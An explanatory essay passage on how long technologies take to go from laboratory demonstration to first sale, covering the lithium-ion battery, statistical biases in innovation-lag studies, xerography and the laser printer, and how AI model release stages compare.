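# How long technologies take to get from laboratory to market, and how AI compares

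## The steps between a laboratory demonstration and a product

The lab-to-market lag is the time from the demonstration, when someone first shows a device, chemical compound or program working, to the first sale, when a customer can first buy a product built on that demonstration. This lag is often long even when an invention's uses are obvious, according to the US National Research Council's *Furthering America's Research Enterprise* (2014). Artificial intelligence complicates this because a company can use a finished model in its own projects for weeks or months before releasing it to the public.

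Most manufactured products go through roughly this sequence:

demonstration → engineering prototype → pilot production → proof of safety → first sale → diffusion

A demonstration only has to work, but an engineering prototype must also have the size, weight and durability that customers need. In pilot production, a company makes the product in small numbers, with the kind of equipment a factory would use, to learn whether it can make good units consistently. The law then requires proof of safety before some products, especially medicines, can be sold. For other products, the maker decides how much proof is enough. Diffusion, the spread of the product among users after the first sale, can take years but does not count toward the lag from laboratory to market. For example, according to the National Research Council, American farmers grew almost no hybrid corn in the 1930s, but more than two-thirds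 of them used it by the 1940s. The breeding experiments behind it began in 1906.

### The lithium-ion battery, step by step

A battery has a negative and a positive electrode, separated by an electrolyte that charged atoms (ions) can travel through. In a lithium-ion battery, lithium ions move into the negative electrode during charging and back to the positive one during use.

M. Stanley Whittingham, a chemist at the oil company Exxon, had a working rechargeable lithium cell by 1976, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019). Its negative electrode was lithium metal and its positive electrode was titanium disulfide. With repeated charging, needles of lithium grew across the cell and could cause a short circuit and a fire, and commercial development more or less stopped. In 1979 and 1980 John Goodenough's group at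 Oxford found a better positive electrode, lithium cobalt oxide, but nobody yet had a safe negative electrode to go with it.

Akira Yoshino was looking for a negative electrode at Asahi Kasei, a Japanese chemical company. As Yoshino (2019) recalls in *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery*, he had a promising candidate, an electrically conductive plastic called polyacetylene, but no positive electrode to pair with it. On the last working day of 1982, while catching up on his reading, he came across Goodenough's paper describing one. Early in 1983 he got the two materials to work together in a test tube.

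That cell could not have become a product because polyacetylene broke down in heat and had such a low density that a battery made with it would have been about as bulky as a lead-acid battery of the same capacity. In 1984 the group tried carbon from various manufacturers, but none of the samples worked. The group then found that another division of the company was developing a new kind of carbon fiber that worked. In 1985 Yoshino filed a patent on the combination of carbon and lithium cobalt oxide, the first version small and light enough for the market.

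The group then had to test the battery's safety. No guideline or regulation covered this kind of battery, so they borrowed more than ten tests from similar products. They doubted they could get a permit to run the tests on a riverbank near the laboratory, and the company's explosives business lent them its test site in the mountains. The carbon cell showed no sign of danger an hour after they dropped a steel weight on it there, whereas a lithium-metal cell had begun to burn fiercely 20 seconds after the same treatment.

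Production was harder for Asahi Kasei. It had never made rechargeable batteries, lacked the coating and winding machines, and managed only crude prototypes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Asahi Kasei Struggles with Commercialization*. Sony made the first sale in 1991, according to Murata, which later took over Sony's battery business. By then the design had changed again, with petroleum coke in place of the carbon fiber and a different lithium salt in the electrolyte.

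Lithium-ion batteries then spread unevenly. Most of the first handheld phones used nickel-metal hydride batteries. The next generation ran on 3 volts instead of 5.5, so one lithium-ion cell could replace three nickel-metal hydride cells, and phones soon switched completely to lithium-ion. Cars did not overtake portable electronics as a market for lithium-ion batteries, measured by capacity, until 2017.

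### How the choice of dates changes the lag

The lag is a subtraction:

lab-to-market lag = date of first sale − date of demonstration

The only difficulty in calculating the time to market is choosing the dates. Here are four defensible starting points for the same battery, each measured to Sony's sale in 1991.

| Start event | Date | Source | Years to 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rechargeable cell with lithium metal and titanium disulfide | 1976 | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | 15 |
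| Lithium cobalt oxide as positive electrode | 1979/80 | Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences | 11 or 12 |
| Test-tube cell with polyacetylene | 1983 | Yoshino | 8 |
| Cell with carbon and lithium cobalt oxide | 1985 | Yoshino | 6 |

Sources differ on the date of the "first prototype" of the lithium-ion battery. Asahi Kasei's *Interview with Dr. Akira Yoshino* dates it to 1983, while a Nobel Prize biography of Yoshino uses the phrase only for the carbon cell of 1985. The accounts differ only in which cell they call the first prototype, not in what happened in either year.

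The end date also depends on which product counts as the first. A Canadian company, Moli Energy, was selling rechargeable lithium-metal batteries before Sony's battery reached the market. According to Asia Business Daily, a phone from the Japanese operator NTT used them in 1988, followed by a fire in August 1989 and a recall of 10,000 units. If that phone counts as the first sale, the lag from 1976 is twelve years instead of fifteen. Exxon may have been earlier still. Whittingham (2019), in *The Origins of the Lithium Battery*, refers to Exxon's "commercial cells" and describes a desk paperweight from 1977 whose lithium battery was still running a clock in 2019. Battery Technology, a trade publication, reports that a Swiss company sold a solar wristwatch containing a tiny version. If the watch counts, the lag may be only a few years.

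The definition requires a product built on the demonstration, so the lag for Sony's battery is six years, counted from the carbon cell of 1985. Sony's battery contained neither of Whittingham's 1976 electrodes, so his cell should be paired with whatever Exxon first sold. The fifteen-year figure is still useful as a measure of the time from the first rechargeable cell of this general type to one that people could safely carry around in large numbers.

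The gap can be much wider than that. In 1953 the American glassmaker Corning accidentally discovered a glass-ceramic that bounced when it fell, and further research on strengthening glass led to a product called Chemcor in 1961. Corning shelved Chemcor in 1971 because it lacked a steady market, then brought back a reformulated version in 2007 for the iPhone screen. By the National Research Council's account, the lag could be reported as eight years, counting to Chemcor's launch, or fifty-four, counting to the iPhone.

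If two dates are known only to the year, the lag calculated from them can be off by almost a year in either direction. That hardly matters for a fifteen-year lag, but it makes the figure useless for an AI model with a six-week lag, so AI dates have to be accurate to the day, or at least to the week.

The subtraction also leaves out everything before the demonstration. That includes much of what the National Research Council describes as a "valley of death", the stretch before the laboratory prototype when nobody wants to pay for the costly and risky work of proving a concept.

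### The objection that innovation does not run in a line

A row of steps joined by arrows resembles what scholars call the linear model of innovation, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. The model's origin is obscure. According to *The Linear Model of Innovation*, a history of the idea, its users rarely cited a source, though some trace it to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science: The Endless Frontier*.

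In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg reject the linear model, in which research leads to development, then production, then marketing. They object that the model leaves out how a failed test, a sales figure or a user's complaint changes the design. They also deny that research usually comes first. Engineers mostly start from a design and what they already know, and turn to new research when that knowledge runs out. People had been building and improving bicycles for a century, they point out, without a satisfactory theory of why a ridden bicycle stays up.

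Their replacement, the chain-linked model, has five paths. The first runs from a possible market through design, testing, redesign and production to sale. The second is feedback, from each step to earlier ones and from users to the next design. The third connects every step to existing knowledge and, where that falls short, to new research. The fourth, taken only occasionally, leads directly from new science to a radical invention, such as the laser. In the fifth, products aid science, as the microscope aided Pasteur.

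Work on the lithium-ion battery moved back and forth between stages rather than in a straight line. Yoshino discovered that he lacked a positive electrode only when he tried to assemble a whole battery. Faults in the 1983 cell sent the group back to searching for materials, and safety testing came before anyone could manufacture the battery properly. Kline and Rosenberg call this the "false summit" effect, in which solving one problem reveals another behind it. It is one reason nobody can tell from an initial plan how long a technology will take to reach the market.

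Their most awkward point for anyone measuring lags is that it is a "serious mistake" to treat an innovation as one well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise day. Most important innovations change drastically after they first appear, and the later changes may matter more than the original. They cite John Enos's 1958 study of four oil-refining processes, in which improvements made after introduction cut costs by considerably more per year than the introduction itself had.

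This is right, and it rules out statements such as "the lithium-ion battery arrived in 1991". We can still say "Sony first sold a carbon and lithium cobalt oxide battery in 1991", which is true however many loops came before and however much the battery improved afterward. The lag between two named events can be measured whether or not the path between them was straight. Anyone reporting a lag must name both events and compare it only with lags between events of the same kind. The lag does not measure importance, since much of an innovation's value may come after the first sale.

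### Four dates for an AI model

For an AI model there are four events that can carry a date.

| AI event | Nearest event for other products |
|---|---|
| End of training | A finished unit comes off the pilot line |
| Wide internal use | The maker puts pilot units to work in its own plant |
| Limited outside access | A trial with chosen customers, or samples sent to an independent test laboratory |
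| General release | First sale |

The pilot-line comparison holds only after both stages of a model's training are complete. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes these stages in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, a model learns to predict, and so to compress, large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to write code, solve science problems and behave as a helpful assistant. A model that has only been pretrained is still some way from a product.

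Wide internal use has the weakest historical counterpart of these events. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that develops it. Asahi Kasei had little use for its own prototype batteries, but an AI company can use a new model for its own research the same day, so it has less need to sell the model to profit from it. Apollo Research considers it possible that some future systems will only ever be used internally, in which case they would never reach the market. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will be used internally first. Because the risks can also start there, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recommends in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that companies test for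 dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest.

During limited outside access, a few people outside the company can use the model but the public cannot. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. General release is the closest of the four steps to its counterpart, and its date is the easiest to determine, because anyone willing to pay can use the model from that day.

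All four are near the pilot-unit stage, well past a laboratory demonstration like Whittingham's cell in 1976. By the time a company finishes training a model, it has generally built several like it, the method works, and the model is close to the product the company will sell. The AI counterpart of Whittingham's cell is the research result that first showed a technique working, often years earlier.

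Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. That period is comparable to the time between a battery maker's first good pilot units and its first sale. The twelve years from Whittingham's cell to Moli's phone battery also include the search for materials that worked, so they are comparable to the time from an AI research result to the first product that used it. Comparing the six weeks with the twelve years would make AI look about a hundred times faster, but only the battery figure includes that earlier research.

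Sometimes a finished model can do something no earlier model could, which makes it both a pilot unit and a demonstration. The lag for that new ability can reasonably start on the day someone inside the company first sees it, even if nobody outside hears of it until later. This lag is separate from the model's wait to become a product and needs its own label.

Most of the battery's delay was spent finishing the invention, but a company can also choose to delay an AI model that is already finished. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic is holding back its latest frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, for six weeks to build protections against its use in hacking, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the work is not far enough along by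 January.

In the battery's case, outsiders became involved late. Asahi Kasei chose its own safety tests and ran them on its own land, and Moli's customers ran into the dangers of lithium metal in their phones years after Exxon's engineers had encountered them. AI companies work in similar privacy for now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the outside world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and describes a plan to place independent evaluators within the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

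## What studies of many innovations found, and the biases in them

To judge whether one battery's six-year lag was long or short, we need to compare it with the lags of other products. Since the early 1960s, economists, engineers and marketing researchers have collected dates for dozens of products at a time and averaged the lags. The averages range from about 7 years to nearly 40, mainly because the researchers chose different start and end events. Most of them count from an "invention", which can mean a working demonstration, a patent application or only an idea.

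### From an invention to a product on sale

Cracking splits heavy oil molecules into lighter ones that a car engine can burn, and between 1913 and 1950 refiners introduced nine successful cracking processes. Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, traced each process back to the invention that first revealed its general idea, then counted the years to its first commercial operation. He gives the average as 12.8 years, though the nine intervals in his table average 12.1. Enos warns that his selection of inventions is "quite arbitrary". He offers two starting points for the oldest process, which Standard Oil of Indiana first ran in 1913. The lag is 24 years from an 1889 English patent on cracking under pressure, or 3 years from the company's own 1910 design.

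He then compiled a wider sample of 35 products and processes, from the steam engine to nylon and the zipper, choosing ones whose dates were easy to find. For these he counted from the earliest conception of the product "in substantially its commercial form" to the first commercial application or sale, which is close to the lab-to-market lag. The mean is 13.6 years, but a few very slow products raise it. The gyrocompass took 56 years and the fluorescent lamp 79, while twenty of the 35 took eight years or less.

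The times from invention to market don't follow the bell curve that Enos expected. He reasoned that an innovation consists of many independent steps, each taking a random amount of time, so the totals should be normally distributed. But the standard deviation is 16.3 years, which is larger than the mean, and a bell curve with those two numbers would have about a fifth of all products going on sale before they were invented. A better explanation is that in the slow cases one step took far longer than all the others.

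People usually cite Frank Lynn's 1966 study as evidence that the lag has shrunk. In Lynn's figures, the lag falls from about 30 years to 16 and then to 9 over successive periods of the twentieth century.

In his 1977 review *From Invention to Commercialization*, Klein set out to refute the popular notion that technical progress was accelerating. He was the director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto and was defending long patent terms, so evidence of slow innovation helped his case. He measures the lag up to the first year in which a product's income covers that year's costs, which comes after the first sale. For twenty chemical innovations, taken largely from case histories by John Jewkes, David Sawers and Richard Stillerman, the lag averages about 10 years, with a median of 8. Klein writes that fewer than half of them took under ten years, but in his table eleven of the twenty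 did. Seven of Monsanto's own projects averaged 12 years.

Klein also reports nine innovations that the research organization Battelle had studied. These took an average of 18.2 years, ranging from 6 for the video tape recorder to 32 for the heart pacemaker. The recorder needed only existing technology, while the pacemaker required better electronics and materials. Some in the medical profession also opposed the pacemaker, and the Second World War diverted resources from it.

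### Studies that start later or stop later

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield studied how long companies take to turn academic findings into products and processes. He surveyed research executives at 76 large American firms in seven industries about innovations from 1975 to 1985 that they said would have been substantially delayed without recent academic findings. The mean lag from the finding to commercial introduction was about 7 years, counted from the last finding when an innovation depended on several. The lag was longer in bigger firms, by about 0.4 years for every extra billion dollars of annual sales.

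Mansfield counted only research from the fifteen years before a product's introduction, so no lag in his sample can be longer than fifteen years, and the true average must be higher. He says he chose the limit to be conservative, and that some observers, particularly in the drug industry, think it is too short.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, start counting later still. For 32 consumer durables that succeeded in the United States, they measured the time from the last patent filing before launch to the year when substantial sales began. The mean was 8.3 years and the median 7, with the electric knife at 0 and the dishwasher at 23. This measure leaves out most of the inventing but includes some diffusion, the years when a product was on sale and hardly anybody bought it.

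The longest averages come from energy. People usually cite a 2015 draft working paper from the UK Energy Research Centre project *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies* for a mean of 39 years across 14 innovations. Other versions of the review give slightly lower figures. Gross's slide presentation, *Innovation in energy*, gives means of 32.4 years for ten consumer and energy-using products and 50.0 years for four electricity generation technologies, or about 37 years overall. The journal version, *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018), cuts the list to 13 innovations, with a mean of 36.5 years and a median of 32.

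None of these is the time from laboratory to market, because Gross and his co-workers count from the first laboratory test to widespread use. In the journal version, widespread use begins in the year when the number of units in use reached a fifth of its peak, or of its current level if it was still growing. The median time to market introduction was 18 years. For the car they count 69 years, from 1885 to 1954, largely because Americans kept buying more cars for most of the century. The definition of widespread use also affects the result. In the slides, an electricity technology had to supply a fifth of a country's power, and the four technologies averaged 50 years. In the journal version, it had to reach a fifth of its own peak capacity, and the same four averaged 45.

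| Study | Cases | Start event | End event | Mean, years | Median, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, refining | 9 | Invention that revealed the idea | First commercial operation | 12.1 or 12.8 | 13 |
| Enos, all industries | 35 | Conception in near-commercial form | First commercial use or sale | 13.6 | 8 |
| Klein, chemicals | 20 | Invention | Commercial success | 10 | 8 |
| Klein, Battelle cases | 9 | First conception | First realization | 18.2 | 19 |
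| Mansfield | Products of 76 firms | Last academic finding needed | Commercial introduction | 7 | not given |
| Kohli and colleagues | 32 | Last patent filing before launch | Start of substantial sales | 8.3 | 7 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | First laboratory test | Market introduction | 17 or 18 | 18 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 | First laboratory test | Widespread use | 36.5 | 32 |

### Figures that measure something else

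The steepest fall in this literature is in the first company's lead over its first imitator, which begins at the first sale, when the lab-to-market lag ends. Poletti, Engelland and Ling, in *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, describe a 2001 study by Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort of 46 products introduced over a century. The average lead shrank from almost 33 years at the end of the nineteenth century to 3.4 years in the early 1980s. For example, VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet program, went on sale in May 1979, nine months before its first rival, SuperCalc, and that nine-month lead doesn't include the time VisiCalc took to develop.

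Agarwal and Gort attributed the fall mostly to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms. Poletti and his co-authors criticize the sample, which has only 46 data points for a hundred years, includes only products that looked significant in hindsight, and dates launches to the nearest year. Their own data, which run to 2004, show the lead still falling. So imitation probably did get faster, but this doesn't mean that invention did, because a company can quickly copy a product that took thirty years to invent.

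Other studies measure diffusion. *Will It Ever Fly?* models the time from a product's launch until its sales take off, which averaged six years for recent categories. Christophe Van den Bulte studied how fast household appliances spread, also starting from launch. Other research measures the age of the scientific papers that patents cite. That interval ends at a patent, which may come years before a product or never lead to one.

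### Where the count starts

Several products appear in more than one study, with different development times. Enos and Kohli's group agree that the fluorescent lamp reached the market in 1938, but Enos starts from Becquerel's work in 1859 and gets 79 years, whereas Kohli's group starts in 1934 and gets 4. For black-and-white television, Enos gives 22 years, Kohli's group 12, and Gross and colleagues 26. Crease-resistant fabric took 14 years according to Enos and 3 according to Klein, although both use the same year of first sale and rely largely on the same book of case histories. Klein dates the commercial success of the video tape recorder to 1956, the same year Gross's group gives for the invention of the video cassette recorder, which then took another 19 years to reach the market.

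Even within a company, the measured time depends on the starting point. *The Impact of Applied Research and Development on Productivity* cites a 1964 survey of manufacturers by the publisher McGraw-Hill. The time from spending to large-scale production averaged 4.6 years for applied research and 3.5 years for development.

Inconsistent start dates make an average unreliable. They can also make lags appear to shrink over time if researchers trace old products back to early scientific work and recent ones only to a company's patent. This is an easy mistake because the science behind an old product has had longer to become famous.

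### Products that never reached the market

All of these samples consist of successes. Enos picked cracking processes because they had been very successful. Kohli's group left out failures partly because data on them are harder to get, and Gross's group chose technologies that people would recognize as widely used. A realistic history of innovations "would consist mostly of nonstarters", according to *Time for a Change*, an essay on how innovations spread. The essay also cites Gerhard Mensch's 1975 analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, which found that 15 to 40 years typically passed between invention and innovation. That sample was selected for success too, since it consisted of major innovations.

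Suppose researchers demonstrate 100 technologies and 20 of them reach the market, after ten years on average. A study of only the successes would report a lag of ten years. That is correct for the 20, but someone who plans on ten years for a new demonstration is ignoring the 80% chance that it will never go on sale. People often use the average lag for successful technologies this way, to predict how long a new one will take.

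### Recent cases that have not had time to finish

Right truncation is the bias that contributes most to a false trend toward shorter lags. A sample of finished products can include recent inventions only if their lags were short, because those with long lags aren't finished yet.

Suppose that in every decade a new demonstration is equally likely to reach the market after 5, 15, 25 or 35 years, so the average lag is always 20 years. In 1965 a researcher collects every product already on sale and sorts them by demonstration date.

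| Year of demonstration | Years until 1965 | Lags that can appear in the sample | Mean lag in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 65 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1930 | 35 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 20 |
| 1940 | 25 | 5, 15, 25 | 15 |
| 1950 | 15 | 5, 15 | 10 |
| 1955 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The researcher would conclude that the lag fell by three-quarters between 1930 and 1955, although nothing had changed. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, because even a thousand products from 1955 would all have lags of 5 years.

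Lynn's sequence of 30, 16 and 9 years follows the same pattern. If the periods refer to the dates of discovery, a study published in 1966 could include a discovery made after 1945 only if its lag was about twenty years or less, but it could include one from 1900 that took sixty.

Enos published the dates for every case, so readers can check his data directly for bias. All 35 of his products were on sale by 1953, so an invention from 1941 could be on his list only if it took twelve years or less. The early cases are also distorted, but toward slow successes. Apart from five eighteenth-century machines, most of his cases come from a book about modern inventions, and all eight of his inventions from 1852 to 1898 reached the market in 1897 or later. His list therefore has no quick successes from the 1860s, though it could include slow ones. The 30 products other than the eighteenth-century machines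 are listed below, sorted first by date of invention and then by date of first sale.

| Sorted by | Period | Products | Mean lag, years | Median lag, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 1852–1898 | 8 | 32.8 | 26 |
| Invention | 1900–1919 | 6 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Invention | 1920–1945 | 16 | 7.3 | 6 |
| First sale | 1897–1919 | 9 | 17.0 | 8 |
| First sale | 1920–1939 | 9 | 15.7 | 8 |
| First sale | 1940–1953 | 12 | 12.6 | 8.5 |

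The mean lag falls by more than three-quarters when products are sorted by date of invention. When they are sorted by date of first sale, the median hardly changes, and the mean falls less, in a drop that depends on a few extremely slow products, such as the fluorescent lamp. Sorting by first sale avoids right truncation because a product that went on sale in 1944 can be in the sample however long it took. But if the number of inventions grows over time, quick products will be overrepresented among those first sold in any given year, because there were fewer old inventions for slow ones to come from. As long as the growth is steady, this lowers the average by about the same amount in every period and doesn't produce a trend.

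Truncation also affects at least one result that looks reliable. In the sample of Kohli and colleagues, products launched later took less time to reach peak sales, with a correlation of −0.61 between launch year and time to peak. But this calculation leaves out the video recorder, CD player, personal computer and mobile phone, because their sales had not yet peaked. These were four of the latest launches in the sample, and the video recorder had already been on the market for 17 years.

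### Keeping unfinished cases in the sample

The standard remedy is survival analysis, which statisticians use in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. For those patients, the trial establishes only a minimum survival time. Similarly, if a technology is still not on sale ten years after its demonstration, researchers should record its lag as more than ten years instead of leaving the technology out.

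The invented example can illustrate this with four demonstrations from each of the years 1900, 1940 and 1955, one with each possible lag. In 1965 eight of the twelve are on sale. One from 1940 has been waiting for 25 years, and three from 1955 have been waiting for 10. The researcher goes through the lags in order and calculates, for each one, what share of the technologies still waiting at that point went on sale.

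- **After 5 years:** all twelve were waiting and three went on sale, so 3/4 remain.
- **After 15 years:** the three unfinished cases from 1955 have dropped out, because nobody has observed them for that long. Of the six still under observation, two went on sale, so 2/3 of them remain. Overall, 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 are still waiting.
- **After 25 years:** four were waiting and two went on sale, which leaves 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
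- **After 35 years:** the last one under observation went on sale, which leaves none.

The estimate is that a quarter go on sale at each of the four lags, with a mean of 20 years. That is exactly right, even though a third of the cases were unfinished. In general, if *n* technologies are still waiting just before a given lag and *d* of them go on sale at that lag, the share still waiting afterward is

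S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each lag up to *t*. To look for a trend, the researcher computes this separately for early and late demonstrations and compares the results over the range of lags that both groups have had time to reach.

The method assumes that unfinished cases have the same prospects as others that have waited as long. It also needs a list of demonstrations chosen without knowing which would succeed. If some never reach the market, S(t) levels off above zero and there is no mean lag, but there is still a median if at least half eventually go on sale.

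A simpler remedy is to compare the share of demonstrated technologies that were on sale within a fixed number of years. In the example, one in four was on sale within ten years, whether it was demonstrated in 1900, 1940 or 1955. This measure ignores everything that happens after ten years, and it can't yet include technologies demonstrated in the past ten years. The calculation must also include the technologies that never reached the market.

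None of the studies of the lab-to-market lag above has such a list. *Will It Ever Fly?* uses a hazard model, a form of survival analysis, but applies it to the time between launch and take-off. Gross and colleagues list LED lights at 24 years from invention to widespread use, although they note that LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016 and had not met their definition of widespread use. The 24 years is therefore a minimum, but anyone who averages their 13 figures treats it as a finished lag.

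The fixed window can be applied roughly to Enos's list by counting only inventions made by 1933, which all had at least twenty years to reach the market, and only lags of up to twenty years. The five that qualify from 1900 to 1919 averaged 9.0 years, and the seven from 1920 to 1933 averaged 7.7. With so few products, a difference of about a year isn't meaningful. The comparison also can't rule out a change in how many inventions took longer than twenty years or never reached the market.

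### Whether lags shortened before AI

No study here establishes that the lab-to-market lag was shrinking before AI. Right truncation would produce a decline like Lynn's even if lags had not changed, and the decline Agarwal and Gort found is in the time to imitation. Comparisons by date of market launch show little or no decline. In Kohli's sample the correlation between launch year and incubation time is 0.02. Among the Battelle cases that Klein reports, the three that finished in 1960 or later averaged 19 years, against 18 for all nine. Mansfield's average of 7 years for 1975 to 1985 is almost the same as the 7.2 that an earlier study found for innovations of 1953 to 1973 based on academic research. The two averages are not quite comparable, because only Mansfield's study had a fifteen-year limit, and if anything the later lags were longer.

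Gross's group found that recent products seemed to develop and spread faster, but they wanted a larger sample, distributed more evenly over time, before calling this a trend. They also pointed out that their definition favors recent products. An obsolete product has to reach a fifth of its historical peak, whereas a product that is still spreading only has to reach a fifth of today's level, which it passes sooner than a fifth of its eventual peak.

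These samples are too small to rule out a real shortening of the lag. With a standard deviation of about 16 years and nine products in each period, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of nearly 8 years. Even if the typical lag had halved, from 14 years to 7, a study of this size would probably have missed it.

They also have evidence about one part of the lag, the development cycle, which runs from the start of work on a product to its introduction. Kohli and colleagues accept that companies in many industries have dramatically shortened this cycle, and Poletti and colleagues describe how, for example by involving leading customers and suppliers in development and by simplifying their own organizations. There are plausible reasons for the rest of the lag to shorten too. If the pacemaker was slow because inventors had to wait for missing parts and materials, inventors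 should wait less as more parts and materials become available. A product that replaces an existing one can also often use the infrastructure already in place. In the energy review, the LCD television took 20 years from invention to widespread use, compared with 44 for the cathode-ray set it replaced.

The evidence on development cycles covers projects that a company has already decided to pursue. The whole lag also includes years when nobody is working on a product or the parts don't exist, so company projects can get much shorter while the total barely changes. For example, a pacemaker maker that halved its development time in the 1950s would have saved a few years out of a 32-year lag. This interpretation fits these studies best, though the evidence for faster projects is much stronger than the evidence for an unchanged total.

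The best baseline from these studies for a comparison with AI is Enos's median of 8 years from invention to first sale, though some products took decades. That median covers only products that succeeded, and it is measured from invention, while the lag between an AI model's internal and public availability is measured from a finished model. The energy review's 39 years are a poor baseline because they run to widespread use.

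## Computing and printing: waiting for parts, cost and a company to build it

Enos's median of 8 years from invention to sale doesn't show what happened during those years. In computing and printing, products were often delayed even after a successful demonstration, because a component didn't exist, the price was more than buyers would pay, or no company wanted to make them. The photocopier, the laser printer, the mouse and the relational database each faced at least one of these problems. For each, it is worth measuring the time to both the first sale, where the lag ends, and the launch of a product that sold widely.

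### Xerography

Xerography, the process inside photocopiers, relies on a photoconductor, a material that conducts electricity only where light falls on it. The copier spreads static charge over a plate of this material and projects an image of the page onto it. Light from the white areas makes the plate conduct, so the charge drains away everywhere except where the letters are. Powder with the opposite charge sticks to those places, a sheet of paper picks the powder up, and heat melts it on.

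Chester Carlson, a patent attorney who wanted an easier way to copy documents, made the first xerographic image on October 22, 1938. Myers, a former Xerox scientist, writes in *Xerography* that Carlson charged a film of sulfur by rubbing it with a cloth, used dyed plant spores as the powder, and melted the powder with a Bunsen burner.

From 1938 to 1944 Carlson approached more than 20 companies, but none would pay to develop xerography. Then Russell Dayton of the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contract research organization, consulted him about an unrelated patent and became interested in the invention. Battelle did not normally fund outside inventors, but it agreed to develop xerography in return for a share of future revenue.

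Between 1944 and 1949 Battelle found materials good enough for a product, replacing the sulfur with selenium and the cloth with an electrical charging device. It also developed a better powder and a better way to melt it. It found a manufacturer, Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper in Rochester, New York, which was losing ground to competitors and later renamed itself Xerox. Haloid's license took effect at the start of 1947, and the company released the Model A copier in 1949, or in 1950 according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The operator did every step by hand, and a skilled one could make a copy every four minutes. Offices had little use for the machine as a copier, and it succeeded mainly as a way to prepare masters for small printing presses.

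Automation took another ten years, because Haloid had to make all the steps run in sequence inside one machine and then learn to manufacture it. In 1955, according to the magazine Invention & Technology, the company introduced a fully automatic machine that used a rotating drum instead of a plate, but it only made enlarged prints from microfilm. The 914 office copier followed in 1959, although EBSCO says customers could not get it until 1960. It made seven copies a minute at the press of a button, 28 times the Model A's speed. Haloid spent $12.5 million developing it, equal to a decade of its profits, and Myers believes a failure would have ended the company. People worldwide made about 20 million copies in 1955, mostly with carbon paper, and 9.5 billion in 1964.

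The lag to first sale is therefore 11 years, and the 914 came 21 or 22 years after the first image. The Battelle study that Klein reports also gives 22 years for xerography, but it counts from 1937, when Carlson had only the idea. Klein mentions another count of a quarter of a century, starting in 1934, when Carlson began his work.

### The laser printer

A laser printer is a copier in which a laser beam draws the page on the drum, so it needs no original. In the late 1960s Starkweather, a Xerox engineer, was trying to speed up an early fax machine whose light source was too dim, and he replaced the light with a laser. In *Developing the Laser Printer*, he recalls making laser fax copies in 1968 and 1969 and then wondering whether a computer could supply the image instead.

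The parts cost far too much. A spinning mirror with 20 to 30 facets swept the beam across the page, and at first each facet had to be accurate to about one arc-second, or 1/3,600 of a degree. *Birth of the laser print* (Starkweather, 1997) puts such a mirror at $10,000, the laser at $2,500 and the modulator, which switches the beam on and off, at $10,000. The whole scanner cost about $50,000. Starkweather then discovered that a $5 cylindrical lens would bend a stray beam back to the right spot, so a far cheaper mirror would do. The lasers remained a problem for longer. Early ones lasted about 200 hours, and those in Xerox's first commercial laser printer failed so often that the company sent out replacements by air.

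Memory was scarce too. At the prototype's 500 dots per inch, a letter-size page has about 23 million dots, which would fill nearly 3 megabytes. The computer that ran the prototype had 32 kilobytes. Starkweather's colleagues got around this with special hardware that generated the dots for each character while the page was printing. A printer that handles any image needs the whole page in memory, because it can't pause if the data arrive late. Daily Tech News Show's *About Laser Printers* (2024) attributes the high price of all laser printers to this memory requirement. Prices fell a lot in the 1990s as memory got cheaper. Starkweather thought a laser printer invented ten years earlier might have disappeared because of the memory it needed.

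Xerox was reluctant to back the laser printer. Starkweather's manager ordered him to stop because the company sold copiers and this machine didn't make copies. Xerox had also invested in 700 printers of an older design that a laser printer would make obsolete. Starkweather appealed to his manager's superiors, and in January 1971 he moved to PARC, Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto, California. A group there was designing personal computers that drew text and pictures as patterns of dots, and needed a way to put those dots on paper. In November 1971 the PARC prototype printed grid patterns and simple lines of text at a page per second.

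IBM reached the market first with its 3800 printer in 1976, according to History of Information's *Gary Starkweather at Xerox Invents the Laser Printer*. Xerox's 9700, which used the optics and electronics from PARC, went on sale in 1977, six years after Starkweather's demonstration. The 9700 weighed more than a ton and cost $295,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox* (2020). At that price it suited only customers who printed enormous amounts. Xerox needed each machine to print about 300,000 pages a month to break even, and the machines averaged 1.5 million.

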